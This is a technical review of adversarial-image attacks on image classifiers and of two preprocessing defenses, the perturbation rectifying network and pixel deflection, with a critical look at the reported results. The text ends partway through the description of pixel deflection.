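# Perturbation rectifying networks and pixel deflection as defenses against adversarial images

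## Adversarial images and defenses that alter the image first

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. The change is called the perturbation, and it is often too faint for a person to see. Christian Szegedy and co-workers described the problem for deep neural networks in 2013, and researchers have published attacks and defenses in quick succession since. Many defenses retrain the classifier or rebuild part of it. Preprocessing defenses leave the classifier unchanged and transform the image before classification.

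### From pixels to a label

Computers store a color image as a list of numbers. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 in all. Each number ranges from 0 to 255, though many programs rescale them to between 0 and 1. Much of the research on defenses uses ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) uses a version with 1.2 million training images and 50,000 test images, each belonging to one of 1,000 classes.

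An ImageNet classifier is a neural network with 1,000 outputs, one per class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, explain that the network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 and can be treated as probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

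Training a network requires a measure of its error, called the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when the probability is 0.01. The gradient of the loss gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each number used to compute it changes, including the network's weights and the image's pixels. Someone training a network uses the gradient for the weights to adjust them so that the loss falls, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient for the pixels to change the image so that the loss rises.

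In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) use a linear model to explain why very small changes to an image can fool a network. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has n inputs and its weights have average size m. If an attacker raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε, the output grows by ε·m·n. With 150,528 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and a change of 1/255, the output grows by about 5.9, although each pixel value changes by only one of its 256 levels. Random noise of the same size changes the output far less because its effects tend to cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

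### Norms and budgets

Attackers and defenders need an agreed measure of how large a perturbation is, and most use one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single number in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For an image of only four numbers, the perturbation (3, −4, 0, 0) has an ℓ∞ norm of 4 and an ℓ2 norm of 5. The perturbation (4, 4, 4, 4) also has an ℓ∞ norm of 4, but its ℓ2 norm is 8. An ℓ∞ limit therefore lets the attacker alter every pixel a little, while under an ℓ2 limit each altered pixel leaves less room to change the others.

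The attacker's budget, written ε or ξ, is the limit on the size of the perturbation. Its value depends on the pixel scale. A budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale is about 0.039 on the 0–1 scale. This is two and a half times as large as a budget of 4/255 on the 0–1 scale, which is 4 on the 0–255 scale.

Neither norm captures human perception very well, and a real attacker need not stay within a limit on either. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that norm budgets are still a useful test, though not a sufficient one, because a classifier that fails against attacks within them will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too.

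### Attacks on a single image

The simplest of the standard attacks is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from their linear argument. For an image x with correct label y and loss L, it takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel value by ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient of the network's loss with respect to that pixel. In an ImageNet demonstration, an ε of 0.007 changed the label GoogLeNet gave a photograph. This ε is the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, after GoogLeNet converts the pixels to real numbers.

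Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned the single step into many small ones. Iterative FGSM starts from x₀ = x and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

where Clip cuts each value back to within ε of the original, and to the valid range of pixel values. They set α to 1 on the 0–255 scale, and for a budget of 16 took 20 steps. The advantage is that the attacker recomputes the gradient as the image moves, instead of trusting a straight line all the way. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, single-step FGSM cut the accuracy of the Inception v3 network in half even at the smallest budget they tried, 2 on the 0–255 scale, but then made little further headway until the budget passed 32. By 128 accuracy was near zero, largely because noise of that size ruins the picture for people as well. The iterative version did more harm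 with subtler changes at budgets below 48.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general form of the same idea:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here Π is projection, which replaces a point outside the budget with the nearest point inside it. Under an ℓ∞ budget, projection is clipping, so the update is the same as in iterative FGSM. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) mainly added the practice of restarting it many times from random points inside the budget. They ran 100,000 restarts for each of a handful of images from two small-image datasets, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find much better perturbations than PGD, which is why PGD became a standard test.

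DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary between two classes, and repeats until the label changes. It multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02 to make sure the image has crossed the boundary. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimizes the squared ℓ2 distance from the original image plus a penalty that stops falling once the wrong class leads by a chosen margin κ.

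DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 0 both stop close to the decision boundary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) points out that with κ = 0 the wrong class scores only slightly higher than the next class. The perturbations are therefore tiny. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool needed an average ℓ2 norm of about 0.2% of the image's norm, while FGSM needed 4.7% to fool the network on 90% of images. Almost any change to the pixels may push an image this close to the boundary back across it, so restoring the label after either attack is a fairly mild test of a defense.

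### Universal perturbations

The attacks above start afresh for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single fixed perturbation can fool a classifier on most images. Write C(x) for the label that the classifier gives to image x. A perturbation v is a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) if it meets two conditions:

P( C(x + v) ≠ C(x) ) ≥ r  and  ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ

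The probability is over natural images x, the norm is ℓ2 or ℓ∞, ξ is the budget, and r is the target fooling ratio. The fooling ratio is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds v, including images that the classifier had already mislabeled. CaffeNet, one of the older networks in these experiments, mislabels 42.6% of ImageNet images even without an attack.

Their algorithm builds v up from a set of sample images:

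1. Start with v = 0.
2. Go through the images one by one. If v already changes an image's label, move on. If it does not, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra perturbation Δv that, on top of v, changes the label.
3. Add Δv to v and project the sum back into the budget. For ℓ∞ this means cutting every entry back to between −ξ and ξ; for ℓ2 it means shrinking the whole vector until its length is ξ.
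4. At the end of the pass, measure the fooling ratio on the whole set. Stop if it has reached r, and otherwise make another pass.

Several passes over the images are usually necessary, because changing the perturbation to fool the network on one image, or projecting it back within the size limit, can undo its effect on an earlier image. The algorithm looks for any universal perturbation within the limit, not the smallest one, and the result depends on the order of the images. Five different shufflings gave five clearly different perturbations for GoogLeNet, with normalized inner products of at most 0.1 (identical ones would score 1), so a defender cannot learn one pattern and subtract it.

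Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set ξ to 10 for the ℓ∞ norm and 2,000 for the ℓ2 norm, both on the 0–255 scale. The average ImageNet image has norms of about 250 and 50,000, so each limit is about 4% of the image's norm. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 means a typical change of about 5 levels per value. That is still hard to see, but its relative size is roughly twenty times that of the perturbations DeepFool computes for each image to fool GoogLeNet.

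With 10,000 training images, ten per class, the ℓ∞ perturbations reached fooling ratios between 77.8% and 93.7% on validation images that had played no part in the computation. Even 500 images, fewer than one per class, sufficed to fool GoogLeNet on more than 30% of them. The perturbations also carried over to other networks, as the ℓ∞ results for three of the six networks show:

| Network used to compute the perturbation | Fooling ratio on VGG-F | On CaffeNet | On GoogLeNet |
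|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 71.8% | 48.4% |
| CaffeNet | 74.0% | 93.3% | 47.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 46.2% | 43.8% | 78.9% |

An attacker has to do the heavy computation for a universal perturbation only once, perhaps on a different network from the one under attack, and can then add the same pattern to every picture. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) surveys later, more flexible ways to compute these patterns, including some that train a network to generate many of them and others that need no sample images.

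Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried retraining a network on perturbed images. They trained VGG-F for five more passes over data in which about half of the images carried one of ten universal perturbations, and then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network. The new perturbation had a fooling ratio of 76.2%, down from 93.7% before retraining, so the network was still easy to fool.

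### What the attacker knows

A defense's reported success rate means little unless we know what the attacker knew. In their 2017 study of detectors for adversarial images, Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge, which apply equally well to preprocessing defenses. Other authors use different names for these levels.

| Level | What the attacker knows | Other names |
|---|---|---|
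| Oblivious | The classifier, and nothing of the defense | Zero-knowledge; gray-box |
| Black-box | The kind of defense and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters | Limited-knowledge |
| White-box | The classifier and the defense in full | Perfect-knowledge |

At the middle level, the attacker can train a substitute on similar data, attack it, and rely on the attack to transfer. Some authors also call an attack "black-box" when the attacker has no access to the classifier, regardless of the defense.

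In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) use "white-box" for attacks in which the adversary can see the classifier's weights. An attacker can meet that definition without knowing the defense exists, and the table would class such an attacker as oblivious. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) complain that many papers claim white-box security on this basis. They regard security against an oblivious attacker as close to worthless in practice, since anyone seriously attacking a system would consider that it might have a defense.

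Results can differ greatly between the levels. One of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested on images of handwritten digits caught 98.5% of adversarial images when the attacker ignored it. The same attack succeeded every time when they aimed it at the defended network, and the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation (on the 0–1 scale) rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule in security engineering, is to assume that the attacker knows how the system works. Carlini and colleagues apply it to defenses against adversarial images. They let the defender keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random choices that the defense makes anew for each image can stay secret, as long as the attacker knows the distribution they are drawn from.

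### The appeal of preprocessing

In the notation of Guo and colleagues, a preprocessing defense replaces the prediction h(x) with h(g(x)), where h is the existing classifier and g transforms the image x. The transformation has to remove enough of the perturbation to restore the original label while keeping enough of the image for the classifier to recognize it. These requirements conflict, and Prakash and colleagues cite earlier work in which JPEG compression, a natural candidate for g, reduced accuracy on clean images by 8%.

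Around 2017 and 2018, the approach had practical advantages. Training a classifier on adversarial images took a lot of computation and, as Mądry and colleagues found, required larger networks. A company could instead put g in front of a classifier already in use without changing the rest of the system. In a contest at the NIPS machine-learning conference, an entry that resized each image at random and padded its edges came second among the defenses. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition (2018)* lists the advantages its designers saw: no additional training, very little extra computation, and compatibility with other defenses. The entry also used an adversarially trained classifier, so its ranking does not show how well the resizing worked alone.

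Early measurements were also encouraging. Guo and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, which labels about 76% of clean ImageNet images correctly, with FGSM, its iterative version, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. Without a defense, the attacks nearly always succeeded. Averaging the network's predictions over 30 random crops of each attacked image restored accuracy to between 40% and 60%. The attacker in this experiment did not know about the defense, but Guo and colleagues expected that random transformations with no usable gradient would also hinder an attacker who did.

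Preprocessing remains a standard category of defense. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists it alongside modifying the model and retraining it. Two examples appeared at CVPR 2018, a computer-vision conference. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, proposed the perturbation rectifying network (PRN), which they train to undo universal perturbations and place in front of an unchanged classifier. Prakash and colleagues proposed pixel deflection (PD), which replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image by wavelet denoising. They tested it on perturbations computed for individual images.

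## How the perturbation rectifying network works and what its authors measured

Akhtar and colleagues built their defense from a detector and a rectifier, the PRN. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, define a rectifier as something that modifies an adversarial image so that the classifier gives it the same label as the clean version.

Suppose an attacker adds a universal perturbation to a photograph of a cat and sends the result to a service that runs GoogLeNet. The PRN takes the perturbed photograph and produces a second picture of the same size. The detector uses the difference between the two pictures to decide whether the photograph was perturbed. GoogLeNet then classifies the PRN's picture if the detector finds a perturbation, and the photograph as received if it doesn't.

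### The rectifier

The PRN is a stack of convolution layers, the standard building block of image networks. Each layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across a picture. At each position, it multiplies the values under each filter by that filter's weights and adds up the products. The sums from one filter form a new picture, called a feature map.

| Stage of the PRN | Size of the output |
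|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 × 3 |
| One convolution with 3 × 3 filters | 224 × 224 × 64 |
| Five residual blocks of two convolutions each | 224 × 224 × 64 |
| One convolution with 3 × 3 filters | 224 × 224 × 16 |
| One convolution with 3 × 3 filters | 224 × 224 × 3 |

A residual block adds its input to the output of its convolutions, so the convolutions only have to learn a correction to the input. The blocks also use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation.

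The filters move one pixel at a time and every feature map keeps the full resolution of the image, so the PRN takes a fair amount of computation to run even though it is small to store. If the residual blocks also use 3 by 3 filters, as is usual, the PRN has about 380,000 weights and applies each of them at 50,176 positions, which comes to about 19 billion multiplications per image. Random resizing takes almost no computation by comparison.

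On the same assumption, each output pixel depends on only a 27 by 27 pixel patch of the input. The PRN also applies the same weights everywhere in the image. It therefore has to work from the local texture of a universal perturbation, and cannot store the whole perturbation and subtract it.

### Training for the label

To train the PRN, Akhtar and colleagues attached it to the front of the classifier and froze the classifier's weights. They then minimized

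J = (1/N) Σᵢ L(ℓᵢ*, ℓᵢ)

over the PRN's weights alone. N is the number of training images. The label ℓᵢ is the one that the bare classifier gives to the clean version of image i, and ℓᵢ* is the prediction of the PRN and classifier together, for an image that may be clean or perturbed. L is the cross-entropy loss. If the classifier labels a clean photograph "cat", the loss falls as the PRN and classifier together give "cat" a higher probability for the perturbed version.

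The training target is the classifier's own label, even when that label is wrong, so the PRN is trained to reproduce CaffeNet's mistakes on the many clean images that CaffeNet mislabels. Akhtar and colleagues chose this target because they wanted the rectifier to restore the classifier's normal behavior without trying to improve it, and they expected this to make training more stable.

The loss has no term for the original pixels, and the problem statement in the PRN paper explicitly allows the rectified image to differ from the clean one as long as the label matches. Chaubey and colleagues, however, describe the PRN's main purpose as restoring the original image by subtracting the perturbation.

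There is a good reason to train for the label. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first tried the more obvious approach of training networks to recover clean pixels. One was an autoencoder, which squeezes the image through a narrow middle layer. The other was a U-net, which has extra connections that carry fine detail around the narrow part. They tested both on images attacked with FGSM and its iterative version, with Inception v3 as the classifier. At a budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale the results were:

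| Denoiser trained on pixels | Average pixel error (0–1 scale) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0177 | 14.5% |
| Autoencoder | 0.0359 | 51.4% |
| U-net | 0.0140 | 20.0% |

The autoencoder's images were twice as far from the clean images as the attacked images were, yet the autoencoder improved accuracy far more than the U-net did. Liao and colleagues traced the U-net's images through the layers of Inception v3 to find out why. The small perturbation that remained grew from layer to layer, and near the output it was almost as large as the perturbation from an uncleaned attacked image.

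They then trained the same U-net to match the classifier's logits on the clean image instead of its pixels. Accuracy at the same budget rose to 75.2%, close to the 76.7% that Inception v3 scores on clean images, although the denoised images contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones. Another version, trained on the true class labels with the loss closest to the PRN's, reached 75.8%. The attacks were computed separately for each image and did not account for the denoiser, so the experiment supports the choice of loss but provides little evidence about universal perturbations.

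Akhtar and colleagues trained the PRN on roughly equal numbers of clean and perturbed images, so that it would not learn to treat every input as an attack. They used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with batches of 64 images. They started with a learning rate of 0.01, cut it by 10% every 1,000 steps, and made at least five passes over the data.

### Real and synthetic perturbations

Training the PRN requires many different perturbations, and real ones are slow to compute. Akhtar and colleagues ran the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on 10,000 images from the ImageNet validation set to produce 50 universal perturbations for each classifier. Half had an ℓ∞ norm of 10 and half an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, the same values Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used. Every perturbation had a fooling ratio of at least 80%, and no two of the same type had a normalized inner product above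 0.15. For each norm, they used 20 perturbations for training and 5 for testing.

According to the supplement by Akhtar and colleagues, computing a single universal perturbation for GoogLeNet took several hours. They therefore expanded each set from 20 perturbations to 250 by mixing existing ones instead of computing hundreds more.

The idea rests on a geometric result about the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the classifier switches from one label to another. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) found that this surface curves toward the image in certain directions, so a short step can cross it, and that many images share these directions. They estimated the shared directions from 100 images for LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. Random vectors built from these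 directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, about as many as the original algorithm did with at least 2,000 training images.

Akhtar and colleagues did not estimate the curvature. They assumed that the real perturbations already point in vulnerable directions, and took a random walk along them. For the ℓ∞ norm the procedure is as follows:

1. Calculate the average ℓ2 norm of the real perturbations and keep it as a threshold. Divide each real perturbation by its own ℓ2 norm, which leaves a direction of length 1.
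2. Start a new perturbation ρ at zero.
3. While every entry of ρ is smaller in size than ξ, draw a random number z between 0 and ξ, pick one of the directions at random, and add z times that direction to ρ.
4. When some entry reaches ξ, compare the ℓ2 norm of ρ with the threshold. Keep ρ if its norm is at least that large, and otherwise discard it.
5. Return to step 2 until there are enough synthetic perturbations.

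Take a toy image of only three numbers, a budget ξ of 10, and two real perturbations, (10, 5, 10) and (−10, 10, 5). Each has an ℓ2 norm of 15, so the threshold is 15. The directions are a = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and b = (−2/3, 2/3, 1/3). One possible walk is:

| z | Direction | ρ after the step | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | a | (6, 3, 6) | 6 |
| 6 | b | (2, 7, 8) | 8 |
| 6 | a | (6, 9, 12) | 12 |

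The walk ends because 12 is above the budget. The ℓ2 norm of (6, 9, 12) is about 16.2, above the threshold, so the algorithm keeps it. Another walk might move 9 along a, 9 along b and then 1.5 along a, ending at (1, 9.5, 10). Its ℓ2 norm is about 13.8, below the threshold, so the algorithm discards it. The threshold removes mixtures in which a few entries reach the limit while the perturbation as a whole is still weak.

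The first walk overshot the budget by 2, and the algorithm as printed doesn't cut the result back. The overshoot hardly matters for a full-size image, because a direction of length 1 is spread over 150,528 values and a single step changes none of them by more than about 0.04.

But with such short steps, a walk would need more than a thousand of them to reach the usual ℓ2 norm, and would mix the 20 directions almost evenly. The result would have an inner product of at most about 0.44 with any one real perturbation, even if all the real perturbations overlapped as much as Akhtar and colleagues allowed. The ℓ∞ example in their paper has an inner product of 0.83 with its closest match, so their program probably took longer steps than the printed version does.

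The ℓ2 version is simpler. It draws z between 0 and the remaining distance (ξ minus the current ℓ2 norm of ρ) and keeps every result without a second test. The first steps are long and the later ones short, so one or two real perturbations tend to dominate. The published example has an inner product of 0.71 with its closest match. In exact arithmetic, the norm approaches ξ but never reaches it, so the loop ends only through rounding or a small tolerance.

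Generating 230 synthetic perturbations took about 1 minute for the ℓ2 norm and nearly 10 minutes for the ℓ∞ norm, where the algorithm discards some of its walks. The synthetic perturbations generally had lower fooling ratios than the real ones. Akhtar and colleagues call the ratios acceptable but give no figures. Adding the synthetic perturbations to the training set consistently made the PRN learn faster and perform better.

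Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, later proposed a neater way to mix perturbations. At each step they take a weighted average of the current mixture and a randomly chosen real perturbation. Averaging vectors within an ℓ∞ budget cannot produce one that exceeds it, and the same procedure works for both norms.

To make the training images, Akhtar and colleagues cut five crops from each of 40,000 validation images, which gave 200,000 samples. They added a randomly chosen perturbation to each sample with probability one half. They repeated this process for each norm and each classifier.

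Testing used the remaining 10,000 validation images. Since the set has only 50,000 images, the 10,000 used to compute the perturbations must overlap with the training images, the test images or both. The overlap probably made little difference to the results, because universal perturbations fool a network on new images almost as often as on the images used to compute them.

### The detector

If every image passes through the PRN, clean images are rectified too, and Akhtar and colleagues found that this sometimes reduced the classifier's accuracy by 1–2%. They trained the detector to avoid this loss.

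The detector starts from the difference between the PRN's input and output, which is the pattern the PRN removed. It converts this difference to grayscale and applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine ripples. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern. The detector then takes the logarithm of each coefficient's absolute value, which brings very large and very small coefficients onto a comparable scale.

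These numbers go to a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with the widest possible margin. Akhtar and colleagues trained it on labeled differences from clean and perturbed images. For an image I, the detector computes B(F(I − R(I))), where R is the PRN, F the transform and B the support vector machine. If the detector labels the image perturbed, the image classifier receives R(I); otherwise it receives I.

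A clean image still has to go through the PRN, because the detector uses the difference between the PRN's input and output. The detector preserves accuracy on clean images but doesn't reduce computing time.

Using the cosine transform to remove perturbations directly would be simpler. One drops the weak coefficients and rebuilds the picture from the rest, much as JPEG compression does. Akhtar and colleagues tried this on GoogLeNet with 10,000 test images, all carrying ℓ2 perturbations:

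| Images given to GoogLeNet | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 69.30% |
| Perturbed, then rectified by the PRN | 65.97% |
| Perturbed, then compressed at the best setting | 47.91% |

Compression weakened the perturbation but also blurred the picture. The defender would also have to choose a compression level without knowing whether a given image was perturbed. The comparison somewhat favors the PRN, because it had trained on perturbations from the same algorithm, while compression involves no training.

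### Four metrics and two protocols

Akhtar and colleagues report four percentages:

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| PRN-gain | Accuracy on perturbed images after the PRN, minus accuracy on the same images before it, divided by the accuracy after |
| Restoration accuracy (their "PRN-restoration") | Accuracy on a half clean, half perturbed test set when every image goes through the PRN, divided by accuracy on the clean images |
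| Detection rate | Share of images that the detector correctly identifies as clean or perturbed |
| Defense rate | The same ratio as restoration accuracy, but with the PRN's output used only when the detector reports a perturbation |

The defense rate is therefore the restoration accuracy of the complete system, PRN+det. Borkar and colleagues use one name for both ratios, and their figures for PRN and PRN+det match the two sets of results in the original paper.

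PRN-gain is the increase in accuracy from rectification divided by the accuracy after rectification, so it is easy to misread as the share of lost accuracy recovered. For GoogLeNet under ℓ2 perturbations, PRN-gain was 77.0% and accuracy after rectification was 65.97%, which implies that GoogLeNet classified only about 15% of the perturbed images correctly without a defense. The PRN therefore recovered about 51 of the 54 percentage points lost to the attack, or about 94%.

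Restoration accuracy averages over clean and perturbed images. GoogLeNet's accuracy on rectified perturbed images was 95.2% of its clean accuracy, but its restoration accuracy in the corresponding test was 97.0% because the clean half of the test set raised the average. The clean images also give a classifier with no defense a score well above zero.

Akhtar and colleagues computed all four metrics under two protocols. Protocol A uses all 10,000 test images and adds a perturbation to each with probability one half. Protocol B does the same, but only with images that the classifier labels correctly when they are clean.

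Scores are lower under Protocol B. Under Protocol A, the defense also gets credit for images that the classifier originally got wrong but labels correctly after processing. GoogLeNet's restoration accuracy for ℓ2 perturbations was 97.0% under Protocol A and 92.4% under Protocol B. The gap implies that about one in ten of its original mistakes became correct, presumably by luck. Protocol B is therefore the better guide to how often the defense preserves a correct label.

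### Results for three classifiers

Akhtar and colleagues tested GoogLeNet, CaffeNet and VGG-F, which they chose because computing 50 universal perturbations for each was feasible. They trained each system on one norm and tested it on both. All figures are percentages, and the letters refer to the protocols.

| Classifier | Training norm | Test norm | Restoration accuracy (A) | Detection rate (A) | Defense rate (A) | Defense rate (B) |
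|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 97.0 | 94.6 | 97.4 | 94.8 |
| GoogLeNet | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | 95.6 | 98.5 | 96.4 | 93.7 |
| GoogLeNet | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | 97.1 | 92.4 | 97.5 | 94.9 |
| GoogLeNet | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | 93.8 | 81.3 | 94.3 | 91.6 |
| CaffeNet | ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 95.1 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 93.6 |
| CaffeNet | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | 93.6 | 97.8 | 95.2 | 92.5 |
| CaffeNet | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | 92.2 | 84.2 | 93.6 | 90.1 |
| CaffeNet | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | 91.7 | 97.9 | 93.2 | 90.0 |
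| VGG-F | ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 93.2 | 92.5 | 95.5 | 91.4 |
| VGG-F | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | 90.3 | 98.6 | 92.2 | 87.9 |
| VGG-F | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | 88.8 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 85.9 |
| VGG-F | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | 91.1 | 98.1 | 93.7 | 89.1 |

The highest defense rate was 97.5%, which the preprint's abstract reports as the success rate. It was measured on GoogLeNet under Protocol A, with training on ℓ∞ perturbations and testing on ℓ2 perturbations. This corresponds to roughly 67.6% accuracy on a test set in which half the images are perturbed, compared with 69.3% on clean images. In the conference abstract, Akhtar and colleagues report a maximum of 96.4% instead.

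Changing the norm between training and testing usually lowered performance only slightly. The largest drop was for VGG-F on ℓ2 perturbations, from 95.5% to 90.0%. On ℓ∞ perturbations, VGG-F did slightly better when the PRN had been trained on ℓ2. This suggests that the PRN learned something common to both types of perturbation.

The detector was less consistent. After training on ℓ2 perturbations, its accuracy on ℓ∞ perturbations stayed near 98% for CaffeNet and VGG-F but fell to 81.3% for GoogLeNet. Akhtar and colleagues point out that GoogLeNet's ℓ∞ perturbations were fainter, with an average ℓ2 norm of about 2,400, compared with 2,850 for the other two networks. Faintness cannot be the whole explanation, because the same detector was 94.6% accurate on GoogLeNet's ℓ2 perturbations, which had an even lower average norm of 2,000.

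Even with a detector that was wrong about nearly one image in five, the defense rate was 94.3%, slightly better than the 93.8% from rectifying every image. A missed harmful perturbation usually results in a wrong label, so most of the detector's errors must have been less serious, such as sending clean images to the rectifier.

The figures also suggest that unnecessary rectification can do more harm than the 1–2% loss that Akhtar and colleagues mention. For VGG-F and ℓ2 perturbations under Protocol B, restoration accuracy was 86.2%, and adding the detector raised the score to 91.4%. The detector helps mainly by leaving clean images alone, which make up half of the test set. For this to add 5.2 points, the PRN must have made VGG-F mislabel about one in ten of the clean images it had labeled correctly. Overall accuracy falls by less, because rectification also corrects some wrong labels.

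*Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) reports an independent test of the PRN on GoogLeNet, using code that Akhtar and colleagues provided. The PRN reduced the fooling ratio of a standard universal perturbation from 78.5% to 21.35%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 69.74% to 68.90%. This broadly confirms the original findings, though about one image in five still changed its label. The PRN did considerably worse against universal perturbations from a different algorithm.

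### Transfer between networks

A defender might want to train one PRN and use it for several classifiers. To test this, Akhtar and colleagues computed the training perturbations on one network and the test perturbations on another. The defense rates for the ℓ∞ norm under Protocol A were:

| Source of training perturbations | Tested on VGG-F's | Tested on CaffeNet's | Tested on GoogLeNet's |
|---|---|---|---|
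| GoogLeNet | 74.8% | 73.8% | 96.4% |
| CaffeNet | 88.9% | 95.2% | 85.4% |
| VGG-F | 92.2% | 93.5% | 88.4% |

Transfer worked well between VGG-F and CaffeNet, which have similar architectures. The weakest result was 73.8%, for a system trained on GoogLeNet's perturbations and tested on CaffeNet's; the same pairing gave 77.3% for the ℓ2 norm. Under Protocol B, the lowest result was 68.2%, for a system trained on GoogLeNet's ℓ∞ perturbations and tested on VGG-F's. The abstract's claim that a PRN trained for one network defends another "with a comparable success rate" is fair for VGG-F and CaffeNet, but generous for a PRN trained on GoogLeNet.

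Akhtar and colleagues conjecture that the defense transfers between networks because the perturbations do. That fits the good results between VGG-F and CaffeNet, which are also the networks most often fooled by each other's perturbations. It does not explain why transfer was so uneven between CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. A system trained on CaffeNet's perturbations scored 85.4% against GoogLeNet's, more than 11 points better than the reverse, although in the original measurements each network's perturbations fooled the other at similar rates.

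### What the experiments left out

Neither the test images nor the test perturbations had been used to train the PRN, but the same algorithm had produced the training and test perturbations, with the same budgets and minimum fooling ratio. Borkar and colleagues note that Akhtar and colleagues reported results for this one attack only. All 230 synthetic perturbations are mixtures of the 20 real ones, so they add less variety than 230 new real ones would. The experiments also did not include perturbations computed for individual images, such as those from FGSM or DeepFool.

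A more serious limitation is that every test perturbation targeted the classifier without the rectifying network, so these were oblivious attacks in the sense used earlier. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already shown why this matters. After they retrained VGG-F on universal perturbations, a newly computed one still fooled it on most images. Their later analysis suggests this happens because a network has many vulnerable directions and can remain exposed to some after becoming robust to others.

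Akhtar and colleagues cite the retraining result as an argument for their own approach, which leaves the classifier unchanged. They did not run the equivalent test of computing a new universal perturbation against the PRN and the classifier together. They acknowledge in a footnote that the combined network is differentiable end to end, so an attacker who had the PRN could use its gradients to compute stronger perturbations. They suggest keeping the PRN secret and say their detector would catch stronger perturbations more easily, but they report no experiment on either point.

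## How pixel deflection works and what its authors measured

Unlike the PRN, pixel deflection doesn't require training on perturbed images. Prakash and colleagues replace a few pixels, mostly away from the main object, with copies of nearby pixels, and then smooth the image with a wavelet filter. The defender chooses how many pixels to replace (K), how far away the copies may come from (r), and how strongly to filter (σ).

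Pixel deflection relies on classifiers tolerating a fair amount of ordinary noise, such as the speckle from a camera sensor, while adversarial perturbations depend on precise pixel values. It also exploits the fact that most attacks change pixels all over the picture, while classifiers respond mainly to the region that contains the object.

### Replacing pixels

The replacement rule has four steps:

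1. Pick a pixel at random, with every pixel equally likely.
2. Pick a second pixel at random from a square window around it. The window extends r pixels in each direction and stops at the edge of the image.
3. Copy the second pixel's value into the first.
4. Repeat K times.

In the main experiments r is 10, which makes the window 21 by 21 pixels, and K is 100. A 299 by 299 image has 89,401 pixels, so 100 replacements alter about 0.1% of it. The published code, in *methods.py*, picks a new location for each color channel, so it replaces single red, green or blue values instead of whole pixels.

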